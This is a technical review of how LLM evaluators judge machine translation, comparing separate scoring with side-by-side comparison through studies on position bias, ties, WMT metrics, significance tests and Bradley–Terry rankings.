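These are DeepSeek-R1's results for English–Chinese. The "easy" and "hard" columns cover only pairs in which the majority of annotators preferred one translation. The annotators were unanimous on the easy pairs and split two to one on the hard ones.

| Criterion | Agreement, easy pairs | Agreement, hard pairs | Agreement, tied pairs | Share of pairs that annotators tied |
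|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 68.6% | 57.1% | 22.0% | 35% |
| Fluency | 73.2% | 58.5% | 6.3% | 38% |
| Style | 64.3% | 57.8% | 2.9% | 70% |

The tied pairs are the bigger problem. The prompt allowed ties, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever declared one for fluency or style. Across all pairs, including ties, it matched the annotators 50% of the time on faithfulness, 45% on fluency and only 20% on style. An evaluator that always answered "tie" would have scored 35%, 38% and 70%. FiRE's headline figures exclude the tied pairs, so they apply only when one translation is better.

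Models that recognise ties tend to miss real differences. For faithfulness, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 74.5% of the tied pairs but only 34.9% of the others.

#### Swapping the order

When the two translations swapped places, the seven evaluators changed about a third of their verdicts on each criterion. Their verdicts weren't clearly less consistent on hard pairs. QwQ-32B kept its faithfulness verdict on 78.0% of hard pairs but only 60.3% of easy ones. This fits poorly with Brocai and Becker's argument, made about school texts and essays, that order matters mostly when two texts are close in quality.

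Combining the criteria helped somewhat. DeepSeek-R1 made the same overall decision in both orders on 76.5% of pairs, and its agreement with the annotators was 65.3% in one order and 65.9% in the other.

Agreement under the standard control for position bias was only 54.1%, mostly because of how ties count. If the 23.5% of pairs with contradictory decisions became ties worth half a point each, agreement would be 54.1% + 11.8% = 65.9%, the same as before.

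Swapping the order of the translations can't remove a model's preference for its own work. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both favoured translations by earlier versions of themselves more than the annotators did. This bias matters more now that the translation systems being compared are often language models too.

### Trained models between the two formats

Developers can also train a model to compare translations, or use comparisons to train a model that scores them. MT-Ranker, which Moosa, Zhang and Yin introduced in 2024, takes the first approach. It reads a source text and two translations, without a reference, and picks the better one, with no option for a tie.

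A dedicated ranker has no clear advantage over a good trained scorer. In FiRE's tests, the largest MT-Ranker model agreed with annotators on 60.7% of English–Chinese pairs and 61.6% of Russian–Chinese pairs. MetricX-24, which scores one translation at a time, reached 61.6% and 67.1%. MetricX-24 was also slightly ahead on the four other datasets where Gao and colleagues compared the two. The models have different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of format, but they show that a scorer with finely graded scores can order translations well while scoring each one separately.

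Training doesn't prevent position bias either. When Gao and colleagues swapped the order of the translations, the largest MT-Ranker's agreement fell from 61.6% to 41.9%. They label both figures English–Chinese, but the first matches their earlier result for Russian–Chinese, so the correct starting figure may be 60.7%, which would make the drop only slightly smaller. Sproat and colleagues found a similar drop on the 47 difficult English–Japanese pairs, from 72% when the better translation came first to 47% when it came second.

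Interleaving the evaluations reduced the problem for prompted models. The comments on the accuracy of both translations were placed together, then the comments on terminology, and so on. With everything in one prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged with 43% accuracy in one order and 74% in the other. With interleaved evaluations, it scored 60% in both orders.

ReMedy takes the second approach, learning from human preferences but producing a score. A reward model of this kind typically learns to give the preferred translation the higher score, much as RankNet did with essays. After training, it scores each translation on its own, which avoids position bias and the need to compare every pair. *Remedy* (2025) compares this method with COMET-22, a metric trained to predict human ratings, using the same underlying language model for both. Learning from preferences raised system-level accuracy by 2.6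 points and single-segment accuracy by 0.9. These small gains suggest that comparison helps partly by providing cleaner training labels, which can also benefit a scorer.

A third design keeps the score but gives the metric another translation for context. In *COMET-poly* (2025), a second translation raised one measure of agreement with human scores from 0.125 to 0.174. A poor second translation helped almost as much as a good one, raising the measure to 0.172, so its quality doesn't seem to matter much. The measure was lower for high-quality translations, at 0.055 without a second translation and at most 0.088 with one.

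### Comparing every new system with the same twenty

Win rates normally depend on the opponents, so a system's rating can change when others join the leaderboard. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, avoid this by comparing each new Japanese–English system with a frozen set of 20 reference systems, or "anchors". They chose the anchors from nearly 200 models so that their win rates ran in fairly even steps from about 2% to 96%. A new system gets its score in four steps:

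1. The system translates 70 texts, 34 into Japanese and 36 into English, which test problems such as levels of politeness and ambiguity.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each translation with the stored translations by all 20 anchors, which gives 70 × 20 = 1,400 verdicts. Software decides at random which translation comes first, and the judge sees each pair in only one order.
3. A program adds these verdicts to the stored verdicts between anchors and fits a Bradley–Terry model, so a win over a strong anchor counts for more than a win over a weak one.
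4. The program converts the system's strength into a score from 0 to 10.

The last step uses this formula:

score = 10 / (1 + e^−(strength − average strength))

A system of average strength gets 5, and one that is a full point stronger gets 7.3. Each new system is fitted separately against the anchors, so adding another system later can't change its score. Judging costs about $7 per system, no matter how many systems join.

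The scores are comparable only while the judge, its prompt and the anchors stay the same, and the provider may withdraw the judge model. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also one of the anchors and ranks second among them. It may be overrating its own translations, since Gao and colleagues found self-preference in other models.

The 0–10 scale also squeezes the best systems together, the problem Lin and Lensenmayer wanted to avoid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9.94 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.89. Converting these scores back into strengths implies that Pro wins about 65% of their comparisons. Two anchors in the middle of the scale, at 5.12 and 4.67, are nine times as far apart, yet the stronger one should win only about 54% of the time. For strong systems, the underlying strengths are more informative than the published scores.

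Lin and Lensenmayer show that their benchmark spreads good systems out more than COMET does, and they describe the judge's ratings as comparable to those of bilingual native speakers on a subset of items. A wider spread doesn't prove that the order is right, and they did not test whether the same judge would have ranked the systems less accurately with absolute scores.

### Do people judge translations better side by side?

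The case for comparison started with human judges, and there is now good evidence about professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three annotators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors under MQM in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking errors. The paired translations came from systems of similar quality. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha on which translation was better or whether the two tied.

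| | MQM, one translation | MQM, side by side | Choice only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Simply choosing a winner hardly improved agreement, but it cost about a third less than MQM. Marking errors with both translations in view produced the clearest gain, but only for English–German.

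Human annotators tied more often when they compared translations side by side, whereas LLM evaluators tie more often when they score them separately. People who worked separately seldom produced ties, at least after averaging three annotators, partly because they marked an error in one translation and overlooked the same error in the other. In Chinese–English, when two translations shared an error, annotators marked the same span in both only 27% of the time when working separately, but 68% when working side by side. Comparison therefore removed false differences from people's ratings, but it mostly adds differences, some of them false, to models' judgments.

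These results are weaker evidence because the separate annotations date from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024. Consistency also rose between translations that nobody had seen side by side (from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English). Song and colleagues suggest that side-by-side work sharpened the annotators' standards, but more practice could have had the same effect.

The format made little difference to which system won. All three methods gave the same winner for nine of the ten system pairs, and the one disagreement could have been due to chance.

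The ORBIT study adds evidence from assessors who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training. Popov and colleagues used F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure how well the errors these assessors marked matched those marked by experts. Assessors who saw two translations of the same source scored 42.8, compared with 37.7 for those who saw one at a time. Nearly all of this gain came from finding more errors rather than marking fewer false ones. Assessors who saw both translations together also ranked them in the same order as the experts in 68.0% of cases, compared with 65.0% for those who saw them separately.

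That three-point difference is about nine pairs out of 300, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. The experts had also compared translations side by side, so their labels may favour evaluators that did the same.

### How far are LLM evaluators from experts?

The same 300 pairs show how well LLM evaluators order two translations of one segment when they judge each separately. GEMBA-MQM marks errors, while GEMBA-ESA and the trained metric xCOMET-XXL both mark errors and give a score. ORBIT's basic version marks errors using a short prompt and two carefully chosen examples, and its larger version merges the reports of three models.

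| Judge | Same order as the experts |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 75.3% |
| ORBIT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 69.3% |
| Assessors, side by side | 68.0% |
| ORBIT with GPT-5.4 | 67.0% |
| Assessors, one translation | 65.0% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 58.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 58.3% |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-5.4 | 57.3% |

The standard GEMBA prompts scored 17 to 18 points below expert agreement, even with a strong recent model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched expert agreement while judging one translation at a time. Across the twelve models that Popov and colleagues tried with ORBIT's prompt, accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 74.7%. Adding two good examples to a detailed prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 56.7% to 64.0%. Putting both translations in one prompt added 0 to 5.3 points, so someone with a weak evaluator would probably gain more from a better model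 or better examples than from changing the format.

### When the difference is one small error

Head-to-head judging can bring much larger gains for chat answers. In Landesberg's matched pairs, it raised GPT-5's accuracy by 20 points, mostly because GPT-5 could tell apart responses that had received the same score. There are several reasons to expect smaller gains for translation.

Two good translations of a sentence share most of their meaning and often many of their words, whereas two chat answers can differ in content, length and approach. FiRE's 65.3% for English–Chinese is close to GPT-5's accuracy on Landesberg's closest pairs, though the models and labels differ. On 500 English–Japanese pairs from WMT's 2021 data, the head-to-head methods of Sproat and colleagues mostly had accuracies of 60% to 65%.

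LLM evaluators are also weakest on minor errors. On WMT's 2023 data, Almaghout and colleagues measured how well two annotators' error spans matched. For major errors, the F1 was 0.45 between two people and 0.31 to 0.43 between a model and a person. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between two people but only 0.12 to 0.17 between a model and a person. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly decide the order of the best systems.

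Seeing both translations can help an evaluator catch a single error that only one of them contains. If one version has "the end of March" and the other "early March", the contrast draws attention to the date, and the evaluator only has to check it against "Ende März" in the source. Longer segments are harder to compare. The experts in the ORBIT study marked more than five errors in an average translation, only about one of them major. Choosing the better translation then means weighing two sets of mostly minor errors, and the contrast doesn't show which set is worse.

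Seeing both translations made the assessors more thorough, but it also failed to do this for the models. When Gemini 3 Flash judged translations separately, it found 38.9% of the errors that the experts had marked. When it judged them together, it found only 32.5%, although a larger share of the errors it marked were real. Perhaps it focused on the differences and skipped faults that both translations shared. That would help it choose between them but make its report a poorer guide to whether either is good enough to publish.

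Head-to-head judging therefore seems to help with translation, as it does with chat, but by less. Even this modest advantage may be partly an effect of coarse scores, because none of the three direct tests used probability weighting or repeated sampling when scoring translations separately. Both methods break many ties without showing the model a second translation.

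## How does each format decide which of two systems is better?

To compare two translation systems, a researcher has both translate the same segments and combines the evaluator's judgements into one result. With absolute scoring, the result is usually the difference between the two average scores. With head-to-head judging, it is a win rate. The system with the higher average score can have the lower win rate, even if the evaluator has judged every translation correctly.

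### The mean difference

If system A's translation of segment i scores aᵢ and system B's scores bᵢ, then over n segments

mean difference = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)] / n

A positive result puts A ahead, but a small lead may only reflect which segments happened to be in the test set. A paired t-test checks this by comparing the difference with its standard error:

t = mean difference / (s / √n)

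Here s is the standard deviation of the n differences. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if t is above about 2 or below about −2, because two equally good systems would produce a value that far from 0 less than 5% of the time.

The test is "paired" because it subtracts one system's score from the other's on the same segment. A hard sentence usually lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) prove that pairing doesn't always make a comparison more precise, but found that it generally did on WMT data.

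Two other tests make no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, which is useful when scores cluster. The bootstrap draws n segments at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the systems, typically a thousand times or more. If A leads in 990 of 1,000 draws, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few segments. A paired permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' scores within segments and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

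### The win rate

Verdicts have no sizes to average, so the researcher counts them:

win rate of A = (A's wins + ½ × ties) / n

Researchers commonly count a tie as half a win, but other rules can give very different win rates. If system A wins 30 segments, loses 20 and ties 50, its win rate is 55% with ties as half-wins, 60% with ties left out, and 30% if only outright wins count. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without its rule for ties, especially since judging each pair in both orders turns contradictory verdicts into ties.

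The usual significance test is the sign test, which excludes ties and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split the remaining segments at least as unevenly as the observed result. A 30–20 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.20, so it is weak evidence that A is better. The same 60% share over 100 segments with no ties would give a p-value of 0.06.

### When the two results disagree

In this invented example, A is slightly better on most segments and much worse on the rest:

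| Segments | A's score | B's score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95 | 90 | +5 |
| 40 | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Average of all 100 | 89 | 92 | −3 |

A has a win rate of 60%, which is just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). But B's average score is 3 points higher. The score differences have a standard deviation of 9.85, so the standard error is 0.985 and t is about 3.05 in B's favour (p ≈ 0.003). B would have the higher average in about 999 of every 1,000 bootstrap draws.

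Both results are correct. The win rate measures how often A is better, while the mean measures how much better one system is on average, so 40 large losses can outweigh 60 small wins in the mean. If A's 80s contain serious errors and B's 90s are only a little stiff, most customers would want B. If all the differences are matters of taste, A may be the better choice because readers would prefer its version more often.

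Another common test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, falls between these two. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each system. The 60 small differences share an average rank of 30.5, and the 40 large ones share 80.5. A's total is 60 × 30.5 = 1,830 and B's is 40 × 80.5 = 3,220, so the test favours B (p ≈ 0.01). According to Gao, Sicilia and Shi, WMT used the sign test in 2012, the bootstrap in 2016 and the Wilcoxon test in 2025.

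The mean has a weakness too, because it depends on the distances between scores. If the evaluator had given A's 40 weak translations an 88 instead of an 80, they would still be the worst in the set, and A's win rate would still be 60%. But A's average would rise to 92.2, putting it ahead of B. Preferring B therefore depends on the distance between 80 and 95 being meaningful, and LLM evaluators' scores can shift by several points when only the scale in the prompt changes.

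Researchers can calculate both figures from scores, since comparing two scores also gives a winner. Plain head-to-head verdicts give only the win rate.

#### How often does this happen?

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao et al., 2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, dialogue and image captioning. The evaluations used 18 automatic metrics, none of which was an LLM evaluator. The paper ranked the systems by average score and then with a Bradley–Terry model, which for two systems favours the one that scores higher on more test items. The two methods ordered 9% of system pairs differently. They also disagreed about the best system in 40% of the evaluations according to the paper's table, or about 30% according to its abstract.

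Translation and summarisation were the least affected of the four tasks. The disagreement shrank with larger test sets but levelled off at around 10%, so it can't all be noise.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend ranking by wins. They argue that it would be odd for the better system to do worse on most examples, and that if hard examples matter more, the test set should contain more of them. Their argument makes sense when a faulty metric produces a few extreme scores. It is less convincing for translation, where good systems make serious errors on only a minority of ordinary sentences, but those errors can matter most. The MQM protocol therefore gives a major error five times the weight of a minor one, and counting wins discards that weighting.

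### Why scores that are mostly 95 can still rank systems

GPT-4 gave more than half of the translations in the GEMBA study the same score, 95, but no two systems had the same average. Ranking systems by their average scores agreed with human annotators on 89.8% of system pairs, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric. GPT-4 did at least as well on a coarser scale, reaching 91.2% when it could give only one to five stars.

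Kocmi and Federmann explain that better systems received more 95s than worse ones. Their sentence ends "therefore getting a lower average score", which makes sense only if it refers to the worse systems. An average can separate two systems if one receives top scores more often.

Suppose an evaluator gives only 95s and 90s. System A gets a 95 on 62% of its segments and system B on 55%:

- A's average: 0.62 × 95 + 0.38 × 90 = 93.10
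- B's average: 0.55 × 95 + 0.45 × 90 = 92.75

The gap is only 0.35 points. Whether it means anything depends on the number of segments. A's scores have a standard deviation of 2.43 and B's 2.49, so if the two sets of scores are independent,

standard error of the gap = √[(2.43² + 2.49²) / n]

With 100 segments per system, the standard error is 0.35, the same size as the gap, so the result could easily be chance. With 2,000 segments, roughly the number for each language pair in the GEMBA study, the standard error falls to 0.078 and the gap is 4.5 standard errors, which is very strong evidence that this evaluator really scores A higher.

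With only two possible scores, the mean and the win rate always rank the two systems the same way. Every win is a difference of exactly five points, so A's lead in mean score is five times its lead in share of wins. If the scores are independent, A wins 27.9% of segments, B wins 20.9% and the rest tie, so A's mean is 5 × 0.07 = 0.35 points higher. Heavy clustering makes absolute scoring behave much like head-to-head judging with many ties.

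### Where clustering does harm

The same evaluator is poor at comparing the systems on individual segments. In the example above, it gives them equal scores on 51% of segments. In practice, Deutsch and colleagues found that GEMBA, using GPT-4, gave two translations of the same segment equal scores in 70% of English–German pairs, 60% of English–Russian pairs and 47% of Chinese–English pairs. Human MQM scores tied less often, in 53%, 44% and 42% of pairs respectively. Metric-X, which gives finely graded scores, tied in fewer than 1%.

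Small test sets are also a problem. A researcher would need almost 400 segments to make the gap of 0.35 points twice its standard error. If B reached 95 on 61% of its segments instead of 55%, the gap would shrink to 0.05 points, and the researcher would need about 19,000 segments to meet the same standard. Pairing usually reduces these numbers, but an evaluator this coarse can't separate two strong systems on a test set of 100 sentences.

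A good result at one level therefore doesn't guarantee a good result at the other. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) also report the reverse in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, where evaluators that agreed well with people on segments did not always agree well with them on systems.

### How WMT grades evaluators at each level

In 2025, WMT used pairwise accuracy after tie calibration to measure agreement on segments, and soft pairwise accuracy to measure agreement on systems. The two measures handle near-ties differently.

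#### Tie calibration

Tie calibration lets evaluators with finely graded scores get credit for ties. It counts two scores as a tie if they differ by no more than a threshold, ε. To choose ε, it tries every gap between the evaluator's scores and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose people give three translations of a sentence 90, 90 and 70, while the evaluator gives them 0.84, 0.82 and 0.60. Without a threshold, the evaluator gets two of the three pairs right but misses the tie. With a threshold of ε = 0.02, it gets all three right. At ε = 0.22, it would also wrongly tie the second and third translations.

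On WMT's 2022 English–German data, the best tie threshold for GEMBA with GPT-4 was 4 points. Since nearly all of GEMBA's scores are multiples of five, that threshold creates hardly any new ties. It makes sense that more ties wouldn't help, because GEMBA already tied more pairs than people did.

GEMBA's rank among 18 metrics ranged from first under tau-b to sixth under calibrated accuracy and 15th under the 2010 version of tau. The 2010 version penalises ties, so breaking all the ties at random could have raised the result for GEMBA with GPT-3.5 from −0.34 to about 0.15.

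Tie calibration can add ties but can't break them, so it can't help an evaluator that gives too many. It also needs human scores for the same test set, and the threshold may not carry over to other data. Deutsch and colleagues found that the best threshold for one metric was fairly stable between the 2021 and 2022 data for English–German, but not for Chinese–English, where the share of human ties rose from 23% to 41%. Tie calibration is therefore useful for comparing evaluators fairly, but a developer without human scores can't rely on it to decide whether two new translations are equally good.

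#### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary system-level accuracy counts the ranking of each pair of systems as right or wrong. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with partial credit.

For each pair of systems, they run a permutation test on the human scores and another on the evaluator's scores. Each test gives a one-sided p-value. A value near 0 means strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence for B, and 0.5 means no evidence either way. The credit for the pair is

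1 − |human p-value − evaluator's p-value|

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. These invented cases show how it differs from the ordinary measure:

| Human p-value | Evaluator's p-value | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the evaluator picks the right system but with little confidence. In the third, it picks the wrong one, but the human scores show little difference between the systems. In the last, it picks the right one with far more confidence than the human scores justify.

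Soft accuracy also distinguishes better between metrics. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, which had 14 translation systems, ordinary accuracy gave the 21 metrics only 11 different values, while soft accuracy gave each metric its own. Across six datasets, soft accuracy increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by an average of 31%. WMT adopted it in 2024.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends publishing an estimated upper bound alongside pairwise accuracy, because noise in the human scores rules out a perfect result. The bound shows how much room for improvement remains.

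### LLM evaluators at WMT in 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation task shows how far apart the two levels can be. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs. They included 12 general-purpose language models with a simple scoring prompt and no examples. These are some of the averages for the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations:

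| Evaluator | Soft accuracy on systems | Calibrated accuracy on segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 with a reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was in the top group for ranking systems but only in the 18th group for segments. YiSi-1 and chrF had the best results on segments. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of words in the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the short sequences of characters that the two texts share.

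Sentinel-src is a useful baseline because it scores only the source text, so every translation of a segment gets the same score. Its accuracy on segments therefore equals the share of pairs that people tied, about 19%. Such ties were much rarer here than in the 2022 English–German data, so an evaluator that ties often loses more accuracy. This probably partly explains Claude 4's low accuracy on segments. GEMBA-v2 averages ten rounds of error marking, which breaks many ties, and it beat GPT-4.1 on segments while using a smaller model.

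Ties can't explain everything, though, because trained metrics with finely graded scores also did worse than chrF on segments. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and have no firm explanation, but they note that the source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were long, and the languages were more varied than in earlier years.

For the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, LLM-based evaluators did well at both levels. GEMBA-v2 was best on systems (0.764), and TASER-Ref was best on segments (0.528). YiSi-1 and chrF need a reference, so they couldn't be used on these pairs. The poor result on segments is therefore partly due to comparing LLM evaluators with metrics that had a good human translation to work from. On three language pairs with weak references, the simple reference-based metrics scored about 0.15 lower at the system level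 than on pairs with strong references.

### Errors that more segments can't remove

A larger test set reduces random error, but not an evaluator's preference for one system. The measured gap between two systems has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + evaluator's bias toward A over B + random error

Scoring more segments reduces random error but not the evaluator's bias. If an evaluator favours A's style by half a point, then with enough segments A's average score will almost certainly be higher than that of an equally good B. In head-to-head judging, a small preference for one system's style can likewise produce a statistically significant win rate.

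Some translation teams had tuned their systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, which likely made COMET-22 less accurate in the 2025 results. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's soft accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed.

They also estimated that a gap of 1.5 points between two systems' average GPT-4.1 scores had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by those scores. But it took a gap of 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human scores would show a significant difference in the same direction. For GEMBA-v2, the figures were 0.7 and 2.1 points. A developer who sees a significant three-point lead from GPT-4.1 should therefore be cautious about assuming that human scores would agree. These thresholds are only a rough guide because they combine 14 language pairs with very different levels of quality.

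#### Combining human and automatic scores

Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose using a small set of human scores to correct this bias. In its simplest form, their estimate is

corrected gap = evaluator's gap on the segments that only it scored + (human gap − evaluator's gap) on the segments that both scored

Suppose the evaluator scores 2,000 segments and people also score 100 of them. On the 1,900 segments without human scores, A leads by 2.0 points in the evaluator's scores. On the other 100, A leads by 1.8 points in the evaluator's scores but by only 0.5 in the human scores. The evaluator seems to overstate A's lead by 1.3 points, so the corrected lead is 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 points.

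The full method also weights the evaluator's scores, with a low weight when they are uninformative. With the best weight, the result is at least as precise as one from human scores alone. When the evaluator has scored many more segments than people have, the share of human annotation saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.5 would save about 25%, so even a mediocre evaluator can be useful, but a correlation of 0.2 would save only 4%. The method always needs some human scores, whatever the correlation.

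### How WMT combined several evaluators

WMT also uses automatic scores to produce a preliminary ranking of translation systems. For most language pairs, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from five evaluators. Two were LLMs, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which scored each translation separately and without a reference. The other three, MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi, were trained metrics.

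Their scales differ, so a plain average would give the widest scale the most influence. For each evaluator, the organisers first averaged each system's scores over all segments. They then converted the averages with this formula:

scaled score = (system's average − median system) / (best system − 25th percentile)

If five systems average 90, 86, 84, 80 and 40, the median is 84 and the denominator is 90 − 80 = 10. The scaled scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −4.4. If the averages were instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the top four systems would all fall between 0.8 and 1 because the fifth scored so low.

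Finally, they averaged the five scaled scores with equal weights and converted the averages to a scale running from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst. They left out CometKiwi when there was no reference, because the other two trained metrics could then do the same job. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, because nobody had established that the other evaluators worked in those languages.

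With equal weights, the three trained metrics had 60% of the influence and could decide the winner. For English–Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, and Command A also preferred Gemini. But all three trained metrics strongly favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, which finished first, while Gemini finished eighth.

Human judgements replaced this ranking for the systems that annotators evaluated. In *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, Dranch (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 had the most wins in the human evaluation. That count covers all the languages, so it doesn't show which evaluators were right about Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues warn that some systems had been tuned for the metrics in the ranking, and that metrics of this kind tend to agree with each other, so adding more of them protects less than it seems to.

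### Ranking many systems

With absolute scoring, ranking ten systems works in the same way as ranking two, because each system has its own average. Head-to-head verdicts need a method for combining results from different pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

This is the formula used earlier for essays and school texts, with each strength written as a power of e. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side.

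The model can also estimate results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A's strength is 1.5 times B's and B's is 1.5 times C's. A is therefore 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of their comparisons. This works only if a single strength can describe each system. A system that is excellent at news and poor at fiction doesn't fit that assumption well.

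#### Which ranking is more stable?

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compares average scores with Bradley–Terry rankings on three datasets. It uses standard metrics instead of LLM evaluators, so its results concern how judgements are combined, not the prompt format.

One test compared nine programs that estimated the probability that a comment was toxic. In each comparison, the program whose estimate was closer to the correct label won. One program, XGBoost, gave only 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, it beat every program that gave an estimate in between, even one that gave the correct label a 99% probability. When it was wrong, it lost by a wide margin. XGBoost was the least accurate of the nine, at 75.4%, yet it came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking because its many narrow wins outweighed its fewer large losses.

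Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 removed the tiny wins and turned 88% of the comparisons into ties. The rank correlation between the Bradley–Terry ranking and accuracy then rose from −0.23 to 0.93. Levtsov and Ustalov warn that frequent ties bring the systems' strengths close together and make a stable ranking harder to obtain. But this result shows that a ranking based mostly on ties can be right with enough comparisons, much as GEMBA's averages were. In a simulation with generated texts where half the outcomes were ties, the ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by average score.

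They also tested the effect of rare, severe errors by adding long random strings to 5% of each system's texts, then ranked the six damaged systems together with the six originals. The damaged version of Llama 2 came fifth by wins but ninth by average edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn a text into the reference. Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that averages can underrate a strong system that makes rare but large errors.

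Part of this effect arises because edit distance has no upper limit, so a few very long strings can ruin an average. The same damaged system ranked sixth by average chrF score, which can't fall below 0. LLM evaluators' scores also have a fixed range, so rare errors would probably affect their averages less than they affect average edit distance. A system that fails badly on 5% of texts might still count as strong for informal chat, but it shouldn't for medical instructions.

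Overall, the paper found average scores more reliable than head-to-head comparisons for ranking systems when the measure of quality is clear. It recommends comparisons when quality is hard to define, as it is for generated text, but its tests included only one dataset of that kind.

#### The number of comparisons

Levtsov and Ustalov found that their rankings became stable with about 12 × m × log(m) comparisons per pair when ranking m systems. For ten systems, that is about 276 comparisons (using the natural logarithm) for each of the 45 pairs. The total is over 12,400 comparisons, or almost 25,000 if an LLM evaluator judges each pair in both orders. Scoring 276 segments from each system would take only 2,760 prompts. The number of comparisons needed also depends on how close the systems are and how often they tie, so 276 per pair isn't a safe minimum for strong translation systems.

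The Bradley–Terry model can link systems through shared opponents, such as a fixed set of reference systems, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare every pair directly. With only two systems, both formats need two prompts per segment, because absolute scoring scores each translation once and head-to-head judging compares the pair once in each order.
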